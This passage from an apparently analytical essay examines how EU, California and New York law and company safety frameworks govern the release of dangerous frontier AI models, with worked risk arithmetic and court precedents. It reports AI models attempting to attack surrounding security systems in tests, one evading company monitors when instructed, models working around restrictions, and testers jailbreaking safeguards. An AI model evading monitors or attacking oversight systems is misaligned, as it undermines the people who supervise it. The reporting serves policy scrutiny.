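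The company first writes a safety framework that defines tiers for each systemic risk, such as levels of ability to help with biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must exceed the current model's abilities. The company specifies the safeguards each tier requires and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which is late enough that it may already have many of its test results.

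Next the company identifies the risks and works out how each could lead to harm. It tests the model, gathers outside evidence and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a phrase like "unlikely". The company then compares the result with its criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability, the model improves later or users bypass the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

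Suppose the company with the pathogen problem has placed its model in a high tier for biology. Under its framework, the company accepts a model in that tier only if the chance of an epidemic is below 1 in 100,000, and it doubles every estimate as a safety margin. The table shows three rounds of the model's assessment.

| Version of the release | Estimated chance | Chance with the margin | Acceptable? |
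|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with the existing safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| Public, with a better filter | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 75,000 | No |
| Vetted laboratories only, with the better filter | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |

The margin changes the outcome in the second round, where the estimate alone would have passed. But the company chose the limit of 1 in 100,000 itself. If it had chosen 1 in 1,000, the first version would have passed with the same expected toll of 100 deaths. The code requires a company to justify its criteria but does not set a maximum level of risk.

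The company must explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and the relevant test results. An outside regulator can therefore check the company's reasoning, and a company that chose 1 in 1,000 would at least have to defend that number.

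Benefits have almost no role in deciding whether to accept a risk. Under the code's measures, a company must consider probability, severity and safeguards, but need not weigh the good a model might do. In principle, then, the limit on risk is the same however useful the model might be. A recital, one of the introductory statements that guide how people read the code, encourages safeguards precise enough to reduce biological dangers without unduly weakening a model's use in medicine. Benefits can therefore affect the choice of safeguard, which is close to Ohlhausen's rule of counting only the benefits that come from the challenged practice itself.

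A company could still consider benefits earlier, by choosing a looser limit because it thinks its models are valuable. The code doesn't clearly forbid this, but the company would have to explain how the looser limit keeps the risk acceptable.

### The code's legal force and the AI Office's first months

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must meet the AI Act's obligations in some other way. The European Commission (2025) says that developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with those obligations, though the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

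Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million fine.

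The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler thinks the requests show that the office expected companies to have used the year before enforcement to prepare. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

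*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers "to get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. This warning and the earlier question fall far short of a recall, so they do not show what risk the office would refuse to accept.

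Its capacity is also in doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported just before enforcement began that the evaluation unit had a staff of 36. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one of the OpenAI incidents from a company blog post. A small team can read and question a company's justification, but it would find it much harder to check the company's estimates independently.

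### The three laws compared

The table compares the laws as they stand, with New York's in its amended form.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Systemic risks, some named in the code and others identified by the company |
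| Degree of probability | "Foreseeable and material" | Same as California | Estimated by the company and compared with its own criteria, with a safety margin |
| Role of benefits | None in the definition; the company may consider them in its framework | Same as California | None in the test of acceptable risk; safeguards should preserve useful abilities |
| Who decides on a release | The company | The company | The company, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
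| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

In all three places the company could lawfully release the pathogen model to the public if its own framework allowed that and it met its other duties. In California and New York it would first have to publish a summary of its assessment. In Europe it would have to persuade the AI Office that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths was acceptable, or at least rely on the office not objecting. I expect the office would be hard to persuade, but no text settles the outcome.

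### Whether federal law will override the states

The state laws may not last, because a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that conflict with it. SB 53 expressly gives way where that happens. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress, through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order can pressure a state but does not repeal its statute.

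In March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Cooley advised companies that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act stood until Congress or the courts acted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year in exchange, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

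The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described EPIC's campaign against every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace these laws.

The effect of any federal law on liability would depend on its wording. A law that overrode only state rules on AI development would remove SB 53 but leave negligence and manslaughter law in place. Companies would then have fewer reporting duties but face about the same risk of a jury verdict against them. A law that also barred lawsuits over the design or release of a model would be a far larger change.

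### Whether compliance would protect a company in court

Complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act does not give a company immunity. Both laws add to the duties under other laws and do not limit any existing "rights or remedies". The RAISE Act does not let private people sue over violations of it, but someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Under a strict-liability bill like the Future of Life Institute's, compliance would not affect whether the developer had to pay.

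In a negligence case, compliance would be some evidence of care. American courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so a defendant can obey it and still be negligent. This matters especially here because the state laws set no level of safety. Proof that a company published its framework on time would not show whether it should have added a $50 million safeguard. Under a more useful provision in SB 1047, the quality of a developer's safety rules, how faithfully it followed them and how they compared with those of similar developers were all "relevant but not conclusive" to whether it took reasonable care. A court could sensibly consider the same factors without such a statute.

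The European process would give a company better evidence, because it requires an estimate, a margin and reasons. It could also help a plaintiff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard of practice. If most frontier developers follow it, a plaintiff in California could ask why the defendant did not. If they all follow it and it proves inadequate, they could all have fallen short of reasonable care, as the 1932 tugboat case showed an entire industry can.

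Breaking these laws would probably hurt a company more than obeying them would help. If a company released a model in violation of its own framework, SB 53 could serve as evidence of a gross deviation, as the skiing statute did in Hall's case. But each AI company writes its own framework, whereas Colorado's legislature wrote the rule for skiers. A company that makes strict, precise promises therefore gives prosecutors a clear rule to hold it to, unlike a competitor that makes vague ones. This is a bad incentive, which the state laws counter only by requiring companies to make their frameworks public and cover certain topics.

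In a recklessness case, a published risk summary, like an internal estimate, would prove awareness but make a gross deviation harder to prove. The company's lawyers would add that two legislatures had considered this kind of risk and chosen to require disclosure, and that New York had even repealed a ban. They would argue that a law-abiding person could not be expected to withhold a model that the law allowed them to release.

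That is a good argument, but probably not a complete defence. Manslaughter and endangerment laws exist partly to cover dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids. The California and New York legislatures also both included a finding that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and neither said that disclosure was enough. A prosecutor could argue that New York's repeal settled only who should police releases in advance, and left juries free to judge them afterwards.

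The argument would be strongest if the company had disclosed everything, including the 1 in 10,000 estimate, to a regulator that raised no objection, but weak if it had satisfied the statute with a vague summary while its staff were warning of something worse.

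## Lab safety frameworks: capability thresholds and the exception for what rivals release

California, New York and the European Union leave each developer to decide how much risk it will accept, so a company's own safety framework settles most release decisions. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each and requires safeguards once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. OpenAI and Google also let themselves consider what rivals have already released, so they may approve a dangerous model partly because the public can already use a similar one.

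### Thresholds at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI uses two definitions of disaster. Its own test, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European code, uses the lower legal thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would count under the second framework but not the first.

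Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two tiers: a "critical" capability level, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and a lower "tracked" level, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), Google published this version in April, and it was still the newest in late September. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out scenarios that could lead to each. It rates a model "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of those scenarios.

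| | OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severe harm, with a lower tier for significant harm | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |
| Biology | High: real help for a novice making a known threat. Critical: help for an expert making a dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Substantial help in a scenario such as a small, low-skilled group mastering complex lab work |
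| Cyberattack | High: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: new attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Substantial help with a major break-in, the exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, or mass fraud |
| Loss of control | High: as useful as a skilled research assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Tracked: enough stealth that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Critical: a large acceleration of AI research, or its automation | Staff lose the ability to test a model's safety before release, or to monitor it in use |
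| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the eye of a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What blocks a release | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Residual risk above an acceptable level | Risk that safeguards have not brought down to "moderate or lower" |

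None of these companies forbids releasing a model just because it reaches a threshold. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology or cyberattack, OpenAI must protect the weights from theft and show that its safeguards against misuse work before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. Google recommends stronger security for the weights and requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also lists possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and verifying users.

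Meta gives an unusually concrete example of what it would accept. On one test of questions that could help someone build a biological weapon, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses typical tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that use these tricks. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times at that rate would get at least one unsafe answer 94% of the time. Meta says it may raise the required percentages for more capable models.

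xAI's framework covers malicious use, including biological and cyber weapons, and loss of control. METR's survey notes that it relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Under the version of August 2025, xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These numbers measure how the finished model behaves, not what it is able to do, so a very capable model could pass if it refused reliably. The survey lists xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

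### The first release above OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that threshold. It was still promising the revision eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had slowed training, partly because of a separate security incident, and had put its largest planned training run on hold.

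OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task, the predecessor tried to do so in 56% of them and Astra in none.

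OpenAI released Astra two days later and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

Neither announcement gives a probability of severe harm. The refusal rate is only part of such an estimate, because the 8.5% of requests that got through might all be useless to an attacker or might include one that enables severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release partly supports this objection. OpenAI's own leaders decided when the safeguards were sufficient, although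 the safety review caused weeks of delay and used a good deal of computing power.

Google was more cautious later that month with its own strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. It initially withheld the model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's framework allows this by treating small, private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones.

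### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold covers only part of what a court would consider in a recklessness or negligence case. It describes what the model could do for someone who tried to misuse it, but not how many people would try, how often the safeguards would stop them or what would happen if they got through.

Google deems a model acceptable if it is below all the capability thresholds, however many people will use it. It considers the scale of a release only for models that have reached a threshold. But a slightly weaker model with a billion users may well be more dangerous than a stronger one that only ten vetted laboratories can use. OpenAI comes closer to a legal test in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it commits to estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although it still defines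 its tiers by what a model can do.

The thresholds also cover few kinds of harm. OpenAI and Meta limit their lists to harms that are immediate or irreversible, which excludes damage that is both slow and reversible. Criminal law has no such limit, and a jury convicted Nathan Hall over a single death. A company could fully comply with its framework and still be reckless about a danger it does not cover.

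In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss the alternative, a risk threshold, which limits the risk itself. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Eventually they would like regulators to set the risk limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much danger the public should bear.

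### From an annual risk limit to a test result

Suppose a company decides that its new model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. That limit allows up to ten expected deaths a year. To turn the limit into something it can test, the company has to work backwards through the steps of an attack.

Say 20 novices a year would seriously try to use the model for this purpose, 10% of them would get past its safeguards, and 1% of completed attacks would start such an epidemic. If the model raises each person's chance of completing an attack by *x*, the limit requires that

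20 × 0.10 × 0.01 × *x* ≤ 0.00001

so *x* can be at most 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. No practical experiment could detect so small a change, but the company can test parts of the task instead. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to the release. If a novice without the model has a 10% chance of completing each stage, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. With the model it may rise to 0.051%, which corresponds to about 22% per stage. The company can measure that with volunteers and harmless organisms, and it has its capability threshold.

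| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk limit | 1 in 100,000 | The company's choice |
| Novices who try each year | 20 | Guesswork |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | Tests, plus guesswork about real attackers |
| Chance that a completed attack starts the epidemic | 1% | Guesswork |
| Largest allowed rise in one person's chance of completing an attack | 0.05 percentage points | Arithmetic |
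| Chance of completing each stage without the model | 10% | Experiments with harmless substitutes |
| Highest allowed chance per stage with the model | 22% | Arithmetic, if the stages are independent and equally hard, which is guesswork |

If 200 people tried instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 22% to 14%. It would also fall to 14% if the company published the weights, because all 20 attackers could then remove the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 99% of attackers instead of 90%, the threshold would rise to 35%. In these examples, a tenfold error in a guess moves the threshold by only 8 to 13 percentage points.

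The assumption that the stages are independent is more dangerous. Some people are better at laboratory work than others, so those who complete one stage are more likely to complete the next. In the extreme case, the same 22% of novices would complete every stage, and the chance of a completed attack would be over 400 times what the company meant to allow.

The companies' own thresholds depend on the same unknowns as this result, but words such as "meaningful" and "substantially" hide them. A developer might still reasonably conclude that the result is too uncertain to rely on. If the company had to defend its decision in court, the table would at least let an expert witness challenge the figure of 20 separately from the figure of 1%.

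### The exception for what rivals release

The example limits how much risk the model adds, but it does not set the baseline for measuring that risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools, so it shrinks whenever a competitor releases something similar.

Under its framework, Meta compares a new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'. It identifies the class at the start of a project, based on factors such as expected abilities, planned form of release and computing power. It tests these models too and publishes their results alongside the new model's. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory task 15% of the time with the new model, 14% with the best model in the class and 5% with neither. The new model raises their success rate by ten percentage points, but its marginal contribution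 over the best model in the class is only one point.

Meta uses the reference class mainly to anticipate risks and decide what to test, and the comparison does not by itself permit Meta to release a model. Uniqueness mattered more in the first version of its framework, which, according to METR's survey, defined thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model cannot do that if an equal is already on the market. For most purposes, Meta now uses the test of substantial contribution, which two similar models can both meet. But the new version is looser about continuing development, which Meta used to promise to stop if it could not mitigate a model's critical risk and now allows if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

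OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to lower its safeguard requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

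These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI may not always need the exception. When its safety group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. Google also considers rivals' models as one factor when it assesses residual risk. It reasons that if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

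OpenAI and Google both define their thresholds against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares how much a model helps with biological threats to what tools available in 2021 could do, and Google compares it to a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore cannot bring a dangerous model below the threshold, but it can reduce the safeguards needed for a model that is over it.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not allow this comparison with rivals' models. But a company that published a framework containing the exception and used the exception as written would probably meet SB 53's requirement to comply with its own framework.

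### A release of downloadable weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe assessing the danger by retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This was the right test for downloadable weights, since anyone could do the same after the release.

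Even after this retraining, the model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The staff also compared the retrained model with other developers' downloadable models and found that it might slightly increase what such models could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

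The comparison with o3 concerns capability and would have supported the release even if no other company had published weights. The comparison with other downloadable models is an argument from marginal risk, and a fairly strong one, because nobody could recall those models. But making it means conceding a small increase in danger, and the next developer to publish weights can include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

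### How the exception would fare in court

A company that relied on the exception might tell a court that it had followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Matching rivals deserves even less weight than most customs. If Google accepts a weak filter because OpenAI has one, and OpenAI accepted it because a third company had none, no company has decided that the filter is good enough.

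Industry custom can also help the plaintiff. METR's survey found that nine of twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, so a developer that set no such conditions would have trouble explaining why it didn't need them.

The company might instead argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with a rival's model. Courts have long dealt with similar claims. When two carelessly lit fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have generally held both people who lit them liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. People injured by an attacker who had consulted two companies' chatbots could make a similar argument.

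The 1932 New Hampshire case *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* is better for defendants. A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire as he fell and was electrocuted. The court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company owed little or nothing for his death. An AI company could try to reduce its damages in the same way, but it would have to prove that its customer would have turned to the rival's model and succeeded with it. That is much less certain than the outcome of a fall that had already begun.

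In a prosecution, the company could also cite the Model Penal Code's requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The prosecutor would answer that the killer used this company's model in the attack that actually happened. No court has yet decided which argument is right for an AI model.

These cases mostly concern who pays after harm has occurred. Marginal risk matters more to the earlier question of whether the release was unreasonable. The main problem there is that small risks add up. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of the epidemic. After one year that chance has risen by 1 in 5,000, which means 200 more expected deaths a year, even though each model looked almost harmless compared with the one before. OpenAI's condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the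 overall risk would not prevent this if the company applied it to one release at a time.

### What withholding a model would achieve

The best reply is that withholding a model prevents little harm when others already offer similar ones. Suppose rivals' models already create a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of the epidemic, and one more similar model would raise it to 1.05 in 10,000. Withholding that model would prevent five of the 105 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the company should weigh $50 million of expected harm a year against everything the public would lose without the model. This is the right comparison under the Carroll Towing formula, because a precaution counts only for the harm it prevents. The same figures would also make it harder for a prosecutor to show a gross deviation.

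The argument treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, though. Suppose that only two companies have models capable of helping with the attack, and that expected deaths are 100 a year whether one model is available or both are. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would save nobody, even though withdrawing both would save an expected 100 people a year. Applying the formula to one company at a time therefore excuses both. The rule about the two fires avoids that result after the harm has happened, but only a regulator or an agreement between the companies can avoid it beforehand.

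The strength of the excuse therefore depends on what the rival has released. If the rival has published weights, the danger is permanent, and keeping a similar model behind a well-guarded service would achieve little. If the rival runs its model as a service, it may later fix the safeguards or shut the model down, but a company that had published its own weights in response could not take them back. The first company to release a model with a dangerous ability cannot use the excuse at all. OpenAI could have used it for Astra only if another company had already released a model with similar hacking abilities.

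A company that wants to rely on marginal risk also needs evidence that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Testing a reference class of models before the release, under the same conditions as the company's own model, would provide some evidence. A general belief that competitors are about to catch up is not enough, because until they do, the company's model adds all of the risk.

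## Claude Mythos and Fable: a restricted release, then a general one

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not offer it to the public. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, which runs on a slightly stronger model, to customers everywhere. The underlying danger had not decreased, but Anthropic said its safeguards had become good enough for a general release. The case for the second release therefore depends mostly on how good those safeguards were and what the public gained.

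The table shows the main decisions, taken from Anthropic's announcements and from its system cards, the reports it publishes with each major model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | What happened to hacking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | More than 50 organisations that maintain important software | Allowed for security work |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | The same partners | Allowed for security work |
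| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | A weaker model answered them |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams | Allowed, depending on the team's level of access |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public | A weaker model answered them |

### The April decision to restrict Mythos Preview

Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and wrote many of the attacks that exploited them.

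Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model only for security work. The company promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety, and wanted defenders to fix the flaws in their software first.

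This reasoning fits the Carroll Towing formula well. The partners' systems make up a large share of what attackers can target, so a restricted release gave defenders much of the benefit with little of the risk from attackers. But the restricted release also left out most of the world's security staff. A hospital would gain from patches to its operating system but couldn't use the model to check its own software.

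Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, did not require the restriction. Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from the model as low, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. The company therefore went further than its policy apparently required, which would be good evidence of care in court. But it would also weaken any later defence that a release was reasonable because it complied with the policy, since Anthropic had once found the policy too permissive.

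Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it had found mistakes late in its testing that could have made it underestimate the model. It also said it was relying more on subjective judgment because the model was too capable for many of its measurable tests. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but was also better than earlier models at working around restrictions.

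### What version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic first adopted the policy in 2023. Earlier versions linked each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if rivals continue. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

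Critics objected that a promise to pause matters only when a developer would rather not pause, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as its models were approaching the more dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may save nobody. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could make the same argument, and most of them probably think so. The change also weakens Anthropic's obligations under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

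Under version 3, as Anthropic describes it, the company must still say whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds and must publish regular risk reports on all its models together. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish how the model changes the analysis. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The first risk report, in February, covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic put Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos six weeks later.

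Anthropic says the policy aims to ensure that, from the point of view of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This aim is closer to the legal idea of a justified risk than a capability threshold is, and it allows for externalized benefits, unlike the European code's test of acceptable risk. However, Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the costs itself, and it publishes the result in words such as "low" rather than in numbers.

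Those words are hard to interpret because Anthropic uses two definitions of catastrophe. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, it means harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for regulators, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe. Under the reasoning in *People v. Hall*, even a low chance of human extinction could be a substantial risk.

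### One model, two sets of safeguards

In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with the same weights but more safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic attributed the change to greater confidence in the guardrails.

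Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows how much capability the safeguards had to restrict. In one test, models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Claude Opus 4.8, then the strongest generally available model, in 8.8%.

Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. The lower tier covers models that help with known methods of attack but need human input for large operations. The upper tier covers models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic added safeguards beyond what it thought the lower tier required, so for the second time its formal threshold did not determine the decision.

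The main safeguard works in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI system, which decides whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It deliberately set the system broadly enough to catch many harmless requests too, because making it more precise would have delayed the release.

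Another classifier covers work on building frontier models, because Anthropic fears speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Under the first version, Anthropic would have made Fable's answers worse without telling the user. The blogger thezvi called this a serious mistake in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic made the intervention visible within 48 hours.

### How well the safeguards held in testing

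Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The public contest tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's and drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock most hacking tasks at once, though two attempts succeeded on single, simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

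Zero successes in 2,000 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as about 0.15%, or 1 in 670. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.15%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 15 successes. Real attackers can also automate their attempts, which participants could not do because they had no API access. Anthropic argues that its safeguards only need to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop an attacker before the damage is widespread.

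The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. After about two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. A plaintiff could ask why the company did not wait another week or two for the result, since under Hand's formula a short delay is a small burden if the result might change the decision. Anthropic could reply that it had never expected perfect safeguards, that the testers had not completed a long attack, and that it could update the classifiers after release.

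### Which benefits belong to which release

Anthropic's strongest argument from benefits was that its models helped defenders, but that help came from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which stayed restricted. Fable routes security work to a weaker model, so helping defenders cannot justify its general release. Much of the science in the June announcement cannot justify it either. Anthropic said its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, but they used Mythos 5. Fable at first routed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

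The benefits that count in favour of the release come from ordinary work with a stronger model. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable changed code throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. This benefits Stripe and, to some extent, its customers. But only the improvement over Opus 4.8, which the public already had, counts.

The safeguards also make the release easier to defend. Withholding the whole model would have denied the public all of its new abilities, whereas with only two fields blocked, the public lost little beyond the useful work in those fields. If the classifiers work, the public gets most of the benefit with little of the added danger. Whether the release was justified then depends on the residual risk from jailbreaks and stolen weights.

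### A biology threshold that moved

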